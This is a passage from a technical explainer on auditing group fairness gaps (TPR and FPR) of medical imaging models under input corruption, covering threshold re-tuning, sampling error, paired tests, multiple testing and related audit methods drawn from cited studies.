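| All scores double | 0.933, 0.841 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.841, 0.691 |
| Noise doubles the spread | 0.691, 0.599 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.500, 0.401 |
| Only sick patients' scores fall by 1 | 0.500, 0.309 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.500, 0.309 |
| All scores fall by 1 and noise doubles the spread | 0.500, 0.401 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.500, 0.401 |

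After a uniform fall in scores, re-tuning the threshold recovers both groups' clean TPRs, even when the model had stopped flagging almost anyone. Because the threshold was in the wrong place, a correction like the score mapping that Roschewitz and colleagues used on mammograms could fix this. After noise, re-tuning to the same FPR gives TPRs of only 0.500 and 0.401. No threshold can restore the clean TPRs at that FPR, so the hospital needs better images or a better model.

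Re-tuning the threshold also separates corruptions that look alike at its original value. It can reverse a doubling of every score but not noise that doubles the spread of scores, and it can reverse a drop of 1 in every score but not a drop only in sick patients' scores.

The noise result shows how a fixed threshold can understate a loss of accuracy. At the original threshold, group A's TPR falls by 0.150, which seems moderate because the model also raises nearly twice as many false alarms. At the original FPR, it falls by 0.341. Group B's TPR falls by 0.093 and 0.290, respectively. At the original FPR, the model would miss 100 of group A's 200 sick patients and 60 of group B's 100, compared with 32 and 31 on clean images.

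In the last row, the effects of lower scores and wider spread cancel out among healthy patients, so the FPR does not change. Staff who monitored only false alarms would not notice that the model was missing half of the sick patients in group A and more than half in group B.

Re-tuning a single threshold cannot correct for a shift in only one group's scores. Suppose a faulty sensor lowers everyone's scores in group B by 0.5 and leaves group A's unchanged. Neither group's AUC changes, but group B's TPR falls to 0.500, and the gap widens from 0.150 to 0.341. Restoring the overall FPR requires a threshold of about 0.86, where the TPRs are 0.87 and 0.56, still a gap of 32 points. If the auditor then restores each group's FPR separately, group B's threshold becomes 0.5 and its TPR returns to 0.691. This second check identifies the cause, but it doesn't determine whether a hospital should use different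 thresholds for different groups. Repairing the sensor would be the more direct remedy.

The following table lists the patterns that an auditor is most likely to meet.

| AUC within groups | TPR gap at the original threshold | After re-tuning one common threshold | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Widens, narrows or returns to its old size | Both TPRs return to their clean values | All scores moved or stretched together |
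| Steady | Changes | The gap remains, but separate thresholds restore both groups | One group's scores moved relative to the other's |
| Falls in both groups | Narrows | Both TPRs stay low | Lost information, with levelling down |
| Falls in both groups | Barely changes | Both TPRs stay low | Similar losses of information in both groups |
| Falls more in one group | Widens | The gap stays wide | The corruption hides more disease in that group |

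Real corruptions will often mix these patterns, and AUC can be misleading even here. It averages over every possible threshold, so a gain at thresholds no hospital would use can offset a loss at the threshold a hospital does use. The TPR at the original FPR is a more direct check.

The auditor should not simply give the re-tuned threshold to the hospital. A threshold of 0 is right for images whose corruption lowers every score by 1, but on clean images it would flag half of all healthy patients. A hospital that receives both kinds of image would need to know which ones are corrupted.

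### When summaries disagree

Different summaries of the gap can lead to opposite conclusions. The next table compares three common summaries of the same TPRs. For both ratios, 1 means equality.

| Corruption | TPR difference | TPR ratio | Ratio of miss rates | Lowest TPR in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.691 |
| Scores fall by 1 | 0.191 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.309 |
| Scores rise by 1 | 0.044 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.933 |
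| Noise doubles the spread | 0.093 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.599 |
| Scores fall by 3 | 0.017 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.006 |

When scores fall by 3, the difference in TPR is 0.017, the smallest in the table. The TPR ratio is 0.27, the furthest from equality, because the model finds 2.3% of sick patients in group A and 0.6% in group B. The ratio of miss rates is 0.98, which is close to equality, because the model misses almost all sick patients in both groups. All three measures are calculated correctly from the same two rates, but only the last column makes it obvious that the model has stopped working.

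When scores rise by 1, the two ratios differ in the opposite direction. Group B's miss rate is about three times group A's, but both rates are low, with 7 missed patients in 100 in group B and 2 in 100 in group A.

Fairness measures can also disagree because of FPRs. When all scores rise by 1, Fairlearn's default measure gets worse for groups A and C, but the ratio-based measure that Kurian and colleagues use would improve from 0.38 to 0.21, since both rates are higher and their ratios are closer to 1.

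An audit should therefore publish each group's TPR and FPR at every severity, with the number of patients and an interval for each estimate, so that readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer. It should also report the lowest TPR and the highest FPR of any group next to the gap, because levelling down cannot improve either one.

Which error matters more depends on what the hospital does with a flag. Missed disease matters most if unflagged patients go home without seeing a radiologist, while false alarms deserve more weight if a flag leads straight to a biopsy. When scores rise by 1, the model finds 51 more sick patients and raises 408 more false alarms, or eight for each additional patient found. That could be a good tradeoff if the follow-up is a second look at the X-ray and a bad one if it is surgery, but the gap between the groups doesn't help to judge which it is.

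The design of the audit also needs to be public. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that reporting performance by group involves many choices, some of which affect the results and conclusions. In a stress test, these include how to define the groups, how to set the threshold, which corruptions and severities to apply, and which summary to report. An auditor who makes these choices before seeing the results cannot pick the severity at which the gap is smallest.

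Regulatory limits on differences between groups may apply to a model's input instead of the model. The FDA's draft limits for pulse oximeters, for instance, apply to the sensor's error. In the earlier example of a model that predicts deterioration, sensor errors within those limits still produced a TPR gap of 22 points. A hospital therefore cannot infer from a compliant sensor that a model using its readings will have similar error rates in each group.

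### Prevalence, case mix and the meaning of a gap

Equal error rates can conflict with accurate risk estimates when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose it affects 20% of one group and 5% of another, and the scores in both groups follow group A's curves. A threshold of 1 gives both groups a TPR of 0.841 and an FPR of 0.159, which satisfies equalized odds. But 57% of flagged patients have the disease in the high-prevalence group and only 22% in the low-prevalence group. A doctor who assumes a flag means the same risk in both groups will overestimate the risk for one group or underestimate it for the other.

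A model that also takes the patient's group as an input can correct this. With these curves, a score of 1 means a 20% risk of disease in the high-prevalence group and a 5% risk in the low-prevalence group. If the hospital flags everyone whose risk is above 20%, patients in the low-prevalence group are flagged only when their score is above about 1.78. Their TPR is then 0.587 and their FPR 0.038. The TPR gap is 25 points, even though the images are equally clear in both groups and every risk estimate is correct.

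Noise makes this conflict worse if developers recalibrate the model afterwards. When the spread doubles, a high score is weaker evidence of disease, and patients in the low-prevalence group need a score of 4.12 to reach a 20% risk. The TPR becomes 0.691 in the high-prevalence group and 0.145 in the low-prevalence group, a gap of 55 percentage points. Leaving the threshold frozen at 1 would have given both groups a TPR of 0.691 and an FPR of 0.309. Recalibration makes the predicted risks match the observed rates again, but the auditor has to remeasure the gap afterwards.

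*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conflict extends beyond differences in prevalence. The paper considers models that make the best possible prediction from the available information, and several ways in which groups can differ, such as in their inputs, their prevalence or how the disease presents. If the model is given each patient's group, its predictions are calibrated within groups in all of these cases, but equal TPRs and FPRs are not guaranteed in any of them. A gap on clean data therefore does not prove that a developer could have built a better model for the worse-served group.

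Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a "controlled evaluation" to the usual results by group. The auditor reweights the whole population so that a chosen characteristic has the same distribution as in one group, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the two match, differences in that characteristic account for the group's results. In US census data, differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income, but generally not when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

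Differences in disease severity could explain the X-ray model's whole gap. In the earlier example, 70% of group B's sick patients had mild disease, and the model detected 60% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones, so group B's TPR was 69%. If the same detection rates apply in group A but only 20% of its sick patients have mild disease, its TPR is 84%. Reweighting group A's sick patients so that 70% have mild disease lowers its TPR to 69%, the same as group B's.

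This kind of match does not show that the model is good because, as Pfohl and colleagues note, if groups differ only in their inputs, even a very poor model can pass the test as long as it ignores group membership. A model that had learned little about mild disease, perhaps because the training data contained few cases from group B, would look the same as one that had reached the limit of what an X-ray can show.

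Even in a stress test, where the patients stay the same, differences in severity can determine which group a corruption harms more. Suppose noise reduces detection to 88% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, again in both groups. The TPR falls from 84% to 78% in group A and from 69% to 54% in group B, so the gap grows from 15 points to 24. Comparing patients with equally severe disease would show no difference between the groups before or after the noise. Yet the model now misses about 11 more of group A's 200 sick patients and 15 more of group B's 100. A hospital that relied only on the matched comparison would overlook group B's larger loss.

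## Telling a real change in the gap from sampling error

An auditor estimates each group's error rates from a limited number of patients, so another sample from the same hospital would give a somewhat different gap. Before interpreting a change in the gap, the auditor needs to know how large a change could arise by chance alone.

### The smaller group limits precision

Suppose a test set has 400 sick patients in group A, of whom the model flags 84%, and 100 in group B, of whom it flags 70%. The TPR gap is 0.14. Each group adds TPR × (1 − TPR)/(number of sick patients) to the variance of the gap, and the square root of the total is the standard error:

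√(0.84 × 0.16/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) = √(0.000336 + 0.002100) = 0.049

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.10, in each direction, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24. Group B contributes 86% of the variance, so doubling its number of sick patients would lower the standard error to 0.037, while doubling the number in group A would lower it only to 0.048. Adding healthy patients would not lower the standard error.

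FPR gaps are usually more precise than sensitivity gaps because most test sets contain more healthy patients than sick ones. With 1,600 healthy patients in group A, 400 in group B and an FPR of 0.16 in both, the standard error of the gap is about 0.02. The greater precision may partly explain why Lotfinia and colleagues found many significant race differences in FPR but none in sensitivity.

Even a high sensitivity estimate is imprecise when the test set includes very few sick patients. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* had only 12 malignant cases in its test set. A sensitivity of 91.7% (11 of 12) has a 95% confidence interval from 61.5% to 99.8%.

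### Comparing the same patients before and after corruption

A stress test runs the model on the same patients twice, which makes changes easier to detect. Suppose that noise has the following effect on the sick patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 400 | 100 |
| Detected on clean images | 336 | 70 |
| Detections lost with noise | 24 | 12 |
| Detections gained with noise | 8 | 2 |
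| Detected on noisy images | 320 | 60 |
| Change in TPR | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The gap grows by 0.06, from 0.14 to 0.20. The variance of each group's change depends on the patients whose result changed:

variance of change = (lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/n)/n²

Here n is the number of sick patients in the group. The variance is 0.000196 in group A and 0.0013 in group B, so the standard error of the change in the gap is √(0.000196 + 0.0013) = 0.039. The 95% interval runs from −0.02 to +0.14, so the noise may have had no effect on the gap, or it may have almost doubled it.

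If the clean and noisy images came from different patients, the standard error would be 0.072 and the interval would run from −0.08 to +0.20. Disease is easier to detect in some patients than in others, and one of two separate samples may happen to contain more of the easy cases. A paired comparison avoids this problem because the clean and noisy images come from the same patients. For the 95% interval around a change of 0.06 to exclude zero, the paired test would need about 1.6 times as many patients and the unpaired test about 5.6 times as many.

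Statisticians use the same arithmetic to compare two diagnostic tests on one set of patients, as in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. In a stress test, the clean and corrupted images take the place of the two tests.

Testing each group separately and comparing the p-values is not enough. Suppose group A also had only 100 sick patients, with 6 detections lost and 2 gained, so that its TPR still falls by 0.04. McNemar's test checks whether losses and gains differ by more than chance would explain, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that its "mid-p" version performs well in small samples. That version gives p = 0.007 for group B and p = 0.18 for group A. But the difference between the two changes is still 0.06, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.15. Because that interval includes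 zero, the separate p-values don't establish that noise harms only group B.

*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes the same mistake in a well-known experiment on the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin had a significant effect in a game that involved trust (p = 0.04) but not in one that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

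The bootstrap gives an interval for the change in the gap without a variance formula. The auditor draws 400 sick patients from group A and 100 from group B at random, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. Each patient's clean and corrupted results stay together. The auditor calculates the change in the gap, repeats the draw thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the calculated changes as the interval. The spinal tumour study used 50,000 such draws to compare its model with others. If the auditor also re-tunes the threshold to restore the original FPR, each draw must include healthy patients, and the auditor must repeat the re-tuning for each one.

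The draws must select patients, not images, because a model that misclassifies one image of a patient is more likely to misclassify the others. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* covers the common case of two eyes from one patient. If 100 patients each have four images, and results within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 images carry only as much information as 160 independent ones. Treating them as 400 independent images would make the interval about a third too narrow. Testing each image with several random versions of the noise averages out the randomness of the noise but similarly adds no new patients.

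### Why the largest gap is too large

Many audits compare several groups and report the largest gap between any two of them, as Fairlearn does. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this measure is biased upward. Even if every group has the same true TPR, sampling error makes the estimates differ, and the largest gap is the difference between the highest estimate and the lowest.

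The table gives the approximate largest gap to expect by chance when every group has 50 sick patients and the same true TPR.

| Number of groups | Expected largest gap, true TPR 0.84 | Expected largest gap, true TPR 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Even when two groups have the same true error rate, sampling error makes the measured gap between them larger than zero on average, because the measure ignores the sign of the difference. This bias grows with the number of groups, so a model could appear less fair by language than by age only because the data contain more languages than age groups.

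Noise can also widen the largest observed gap when it affects every group equally, because an error rate near 50% varies more between samples than one near 0% or 100%. If noise lowers the TPR from 0.84 to 0.50 in all five groups, the expected largest gap rises from 0.12 to 0.16. An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing which two groups to compare before seeing the results and reporting the signed gap.

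To summarise many groups at once, Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, which can be subtracted:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose five groups with 50 sick patients each have measured TPRs of 0.72, 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88. The observed variance is 0.0040 and the average squared standard error is 0.0031. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.0009, so the estimated standard deviation between groups drops from 0.063 to 0.029, and sampling error accounts for most of the observed variance.

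An ordinary bootstrap does not solve this problem, because the measured rates already contain sampling error and resampling from them adds about as much again. In simulations with 100 groups that all had a true rate of 0.8, none of the 1,000 ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. Applying the single correction above within each resample did no better. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice the usual amount, to remove both the original sampling error and the error added by resampling. Their "double-corrected" intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

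They also applied the method to a model that predicts income from records of 48,842 people in the 1994 US census. Without correction, the intervals indicated real variation in TPR between age groups and between racial groups. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. The TPRs may still have differed, since some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up only 0.1% of the test set.

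### Many diseases, groups and severities

An audit of 12 findings, with five group comparisons at six severities, requires 360 tests. If corruption changed none of the gaps, about 18 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The image reconstruction study has the same problem on a tenth of the scale, with 36 comparisons per attribute.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k/m, and flags every result up to the last one within its limit. For five tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.038 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four,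 and Bonferroni flags only the first.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to give each group a p-value and then applies Benjamini–Hochberg. With enough data, this controls the false discovery rate for groups that do not overlap, and for overlapping groups if the outcome is binary. An auditor who searches through very many possible groups should split the data, using one part to find suspicious groups and the other to test them.

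Their test checks whether a disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, which is often more useful than testing whether it is exactly zero. In the clean data above, the gap of 0.14 is 2.8 standard errors from zero but only 1.8 from a tolerance of 0.05. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develop other tests that also allow a tolerance and control the share of groups wrongly flagged. In simulations of 100 audits per setting, the later paper's method detected more real violations than a standard t-test, particularly when the data were skewed.

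Results at different severities come from the same patients, so they tend to rise and fall together, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. An auditor could choose one severity in advance as the main test. Alternatively, the auditor could recalculate the change at every severity in each bootstrap draw and record the largest deviation from the original estimates, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations then serves as a single limit for all severities.

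### Testing the audit itself

A non-significant result may mean that the gap is small or that the audit had too few patients to detect it. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) studied this problem with simulated patients, for whom they knew the cause of each disparity. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, including race, income and insurance. Because all the patients were simulated, the results concern the audit method and do not estimate gaps among real patients.

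For each characteristic, they calculated the smallest gap that the audit should have an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70/n)

Here n is the number of sick patients in the smallest group, and 0.30 is an assumed rate. The gap is the larger of the TPR and FPR differences between any two groups. These are five of the 15 characteristics:

| Characteristic | Average gap | Sick patients in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
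|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.095 | 112 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The disability gap was always significant, but the age gap never was, even though it was larger. Across all 15 characteristics, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of diseases with a significant result. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by the smallest detectable gap.

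The formula is better as a warning than as a cut-off. Twelve characteristics had gaps below the formula's detectable limit for them, yet seven of the twelve had significant gaps in every disease. This is probably because the formula is based only on the smallest group, while the significance test uses all the groups. The paper's general power table is also inconsistent. For 8,000 patients per group, it lists 0.016 as the smallest detectable gap but gives only a 73% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05.

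The same multiplier of 2.8 applies to a change in the gap. In the paired example, the standard error was 0.039, so the test would reliably detect only changes of about 0.11 or more. If an auditor reports this threshold alongside a non-significant result, readers can judge how large a change the test could have missed.

Roy and colleagues also tested a diagnostic for identifying the cause of a gap. It changes the inputs thought to stand in for group membership and measures how much the predictions change. Given the right inputs and only one cause, it classified all 144 cases correctly. Given unrelated inputs, it misclassified all 48 gaps that came from the model, reporting no material disparity in 36 cases and attributing the other 12 to faulty labels. Nothing in its output indicated that it had failed. The diagnostic could return only one answer, so when both causes were present, it attributed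 the gap to the model in 21 cases and to the labels in 27.

The last part of the audit monitored the gap over time and raised an alarm when the accumulated excess over its starting level passed a threshold. At the main setting, it detected 40 of 48 deliberate changes and raised 27 false alarms. The simulations used three random cohorts for each disease. All the false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population will not transfer to another. They did not test this directly, since each run set its threshold from its own early data, and three cohorts are too few to show how often the problem would occur. But the errors varied between cohorts even with thresholds set this way, which is a good reason to test any such alarm on local data.

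### Using records without labels

Expert labels are expensive, and hospitals often have many more records without them. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use both labelled and unlabelled records. Within each group, they use the labelled records to learn how the chance of disease depends on the model's score and on other information, such as age and insurance. They then estimate each unlabelled patient's chance of disease. To estimate the group's TPR, they divide the sum of these chances among flagged patients by the sum among all patients.

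They tested this on a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Compared with using only the labelled records, the method reduced the variance of the TPR and FPR gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%. That makes the standard error about 25% smaller, which would reduce it from 0.049 to 0.037 in the example above. Neither gap was statistically significant with either approach.

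The method assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample of the same population. That assumption would fail if, for example, a label required an arterial blood test that doctors order mainly for patients who look unwell. The method also compares only two groups, and the researchers did not test it on corrupted inputs. In a stress test, the estimated chance of disease would need to account for both the corrupted and the clean flags, or the new TPR could be biased.

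*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reports larger gains from a related method. For predictions of critical outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, using unlabelled records reduced the error in estimates of group performance 5.3-fold for sex, 2.6-fold for race and 2.4-fold for age. These figures average several performance measures, so the gain for TPR alone may differ. The method estimates how the chance of disease varies with the scores and applies the same relationship to every group. If the same score means a higher risk in one group, as it does for group C in the earlier example, the method could underestimate the gap.

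A method that relies on a wrong assumption can give a precise but false estimate of the gap. In one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, an older method substantially underestimated the TPR gap because it assumed the wrong shape for the relationship between scores and disease. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labelled patients and less than 40% with 1,000, because more data narrowed the intervals without correcting the error.

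### Synthetic patients for small groups

Another approach is to generate artificial patients for groups that have too few real ones. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained an image generator to produce chest CT slices for a given age, sex and COVID-19 status. They evaluated a disease classifier on 71,037 synthetic slices and on a small real test set of 16,761 slices, then compared both results with those from a large real test set.

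Ranking the groups by TPR gave the same order on the synthetic images as on the large real set. The rank correlation with the large set was 1.00 for the synthetic images and 0.68 for the small real set, although only seven groups had enough data for this comparison. The synthetic images were less reliable for estimating the size of each group's result. The table shows the average error in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and true labels on a scale from −1 to 1.

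| Real slices in the group | Error with synthetic images | Error with the small real test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

The comparison favours the synthetic images because the large real set was not independent of the generator. The generator was trained on about 72% of the pool from which the researchers drew both real test sets. A hospital with few patients in a group would not have that much data to train on.

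There was also less real evidence than the slice counts suggest. The small test set had about 90 slices from each of only 187 patients, who were spread over ten combinations of age and sex. The synthetic patients may not represent their intended groups well. A separate classifier identified the intended age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images, and guessing among the five bands would give 20%. Generating more images reduces random error, but it doesn't fix the problem if the generator draws older patients' lungs inaccurately.

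### Searching for groups that nobody specified

An audit by age, sex and race can miss a group defined by something else, such as patients with pacemakers. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for such groups among 223,228 chest X-rays, using a model that detects an enlarged heart. An algorithm sorted the images into 15 clusters by their general appearance and the model's predictions. The researchers formed the clusters on one part of the data, tested them on another, and applied a Bonferroni correction, so the differences they found are unlikely to result from the search alone.

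Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 discovered groups, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race and type of view. In seven of the discovered groups, sensitivity differed significantly from sensitivity in the remaining images. One of the two worst-performing groups contained many patients with pacemakers. The group with a sensitivity of 0.10 was associated with men with a high body-mass index.

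Part of this wide range comes from the method, because the clusters depend on the model's predictions. If an auditor put every flagged patient in one group and everyone else in another, the first would have a TPR of 100% and the second a TPR of zero, however good the model was. The group with the highest sensitivity closely resembles the first of these, since the model flagged 98% of both its sick and its healthy patients. The researchers could not link that group to any recorded characteristic of the patients or images, and they could explain several others only partly or not at all.

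The results are therefore better for deciding which images an expert should examine than for measuring unfairness between kinds of patient. Corruption changes the predictions that define the groups, so in a stress test the auditor would have to assign the groups from the clean images and keep them fixed, as with skin tone estimated from pixels.

### Audit volatility and individual fairness

*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies individual-fairness audits that compare each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the data. Small errors in the data can change who counts as similar, and "audit volatility" is the average change in the audit's score that results. It does not measure how much a TPR gap varies under noise.

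Maity proves that a person's set of nearest neighbours stays the same if the closest record outside the set is more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour, where ε is the most that any record can move. If two records each move by ε, the distance between them can change by 2ε. A neighbour can therefore end up 2ε further away and a record outside the set 2ε closer, which reduces the difference between their distances by 4ε.

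The theory holds every prediction fixed and does not cover gaps in TPR or FPR. Those gaps cannot change if predictions, diagnoses and group membership all stay the same. A stress test measures what happens when corruption changes the predictions, so an auditor still needs the paired interval to judge whether the gap has really changed.
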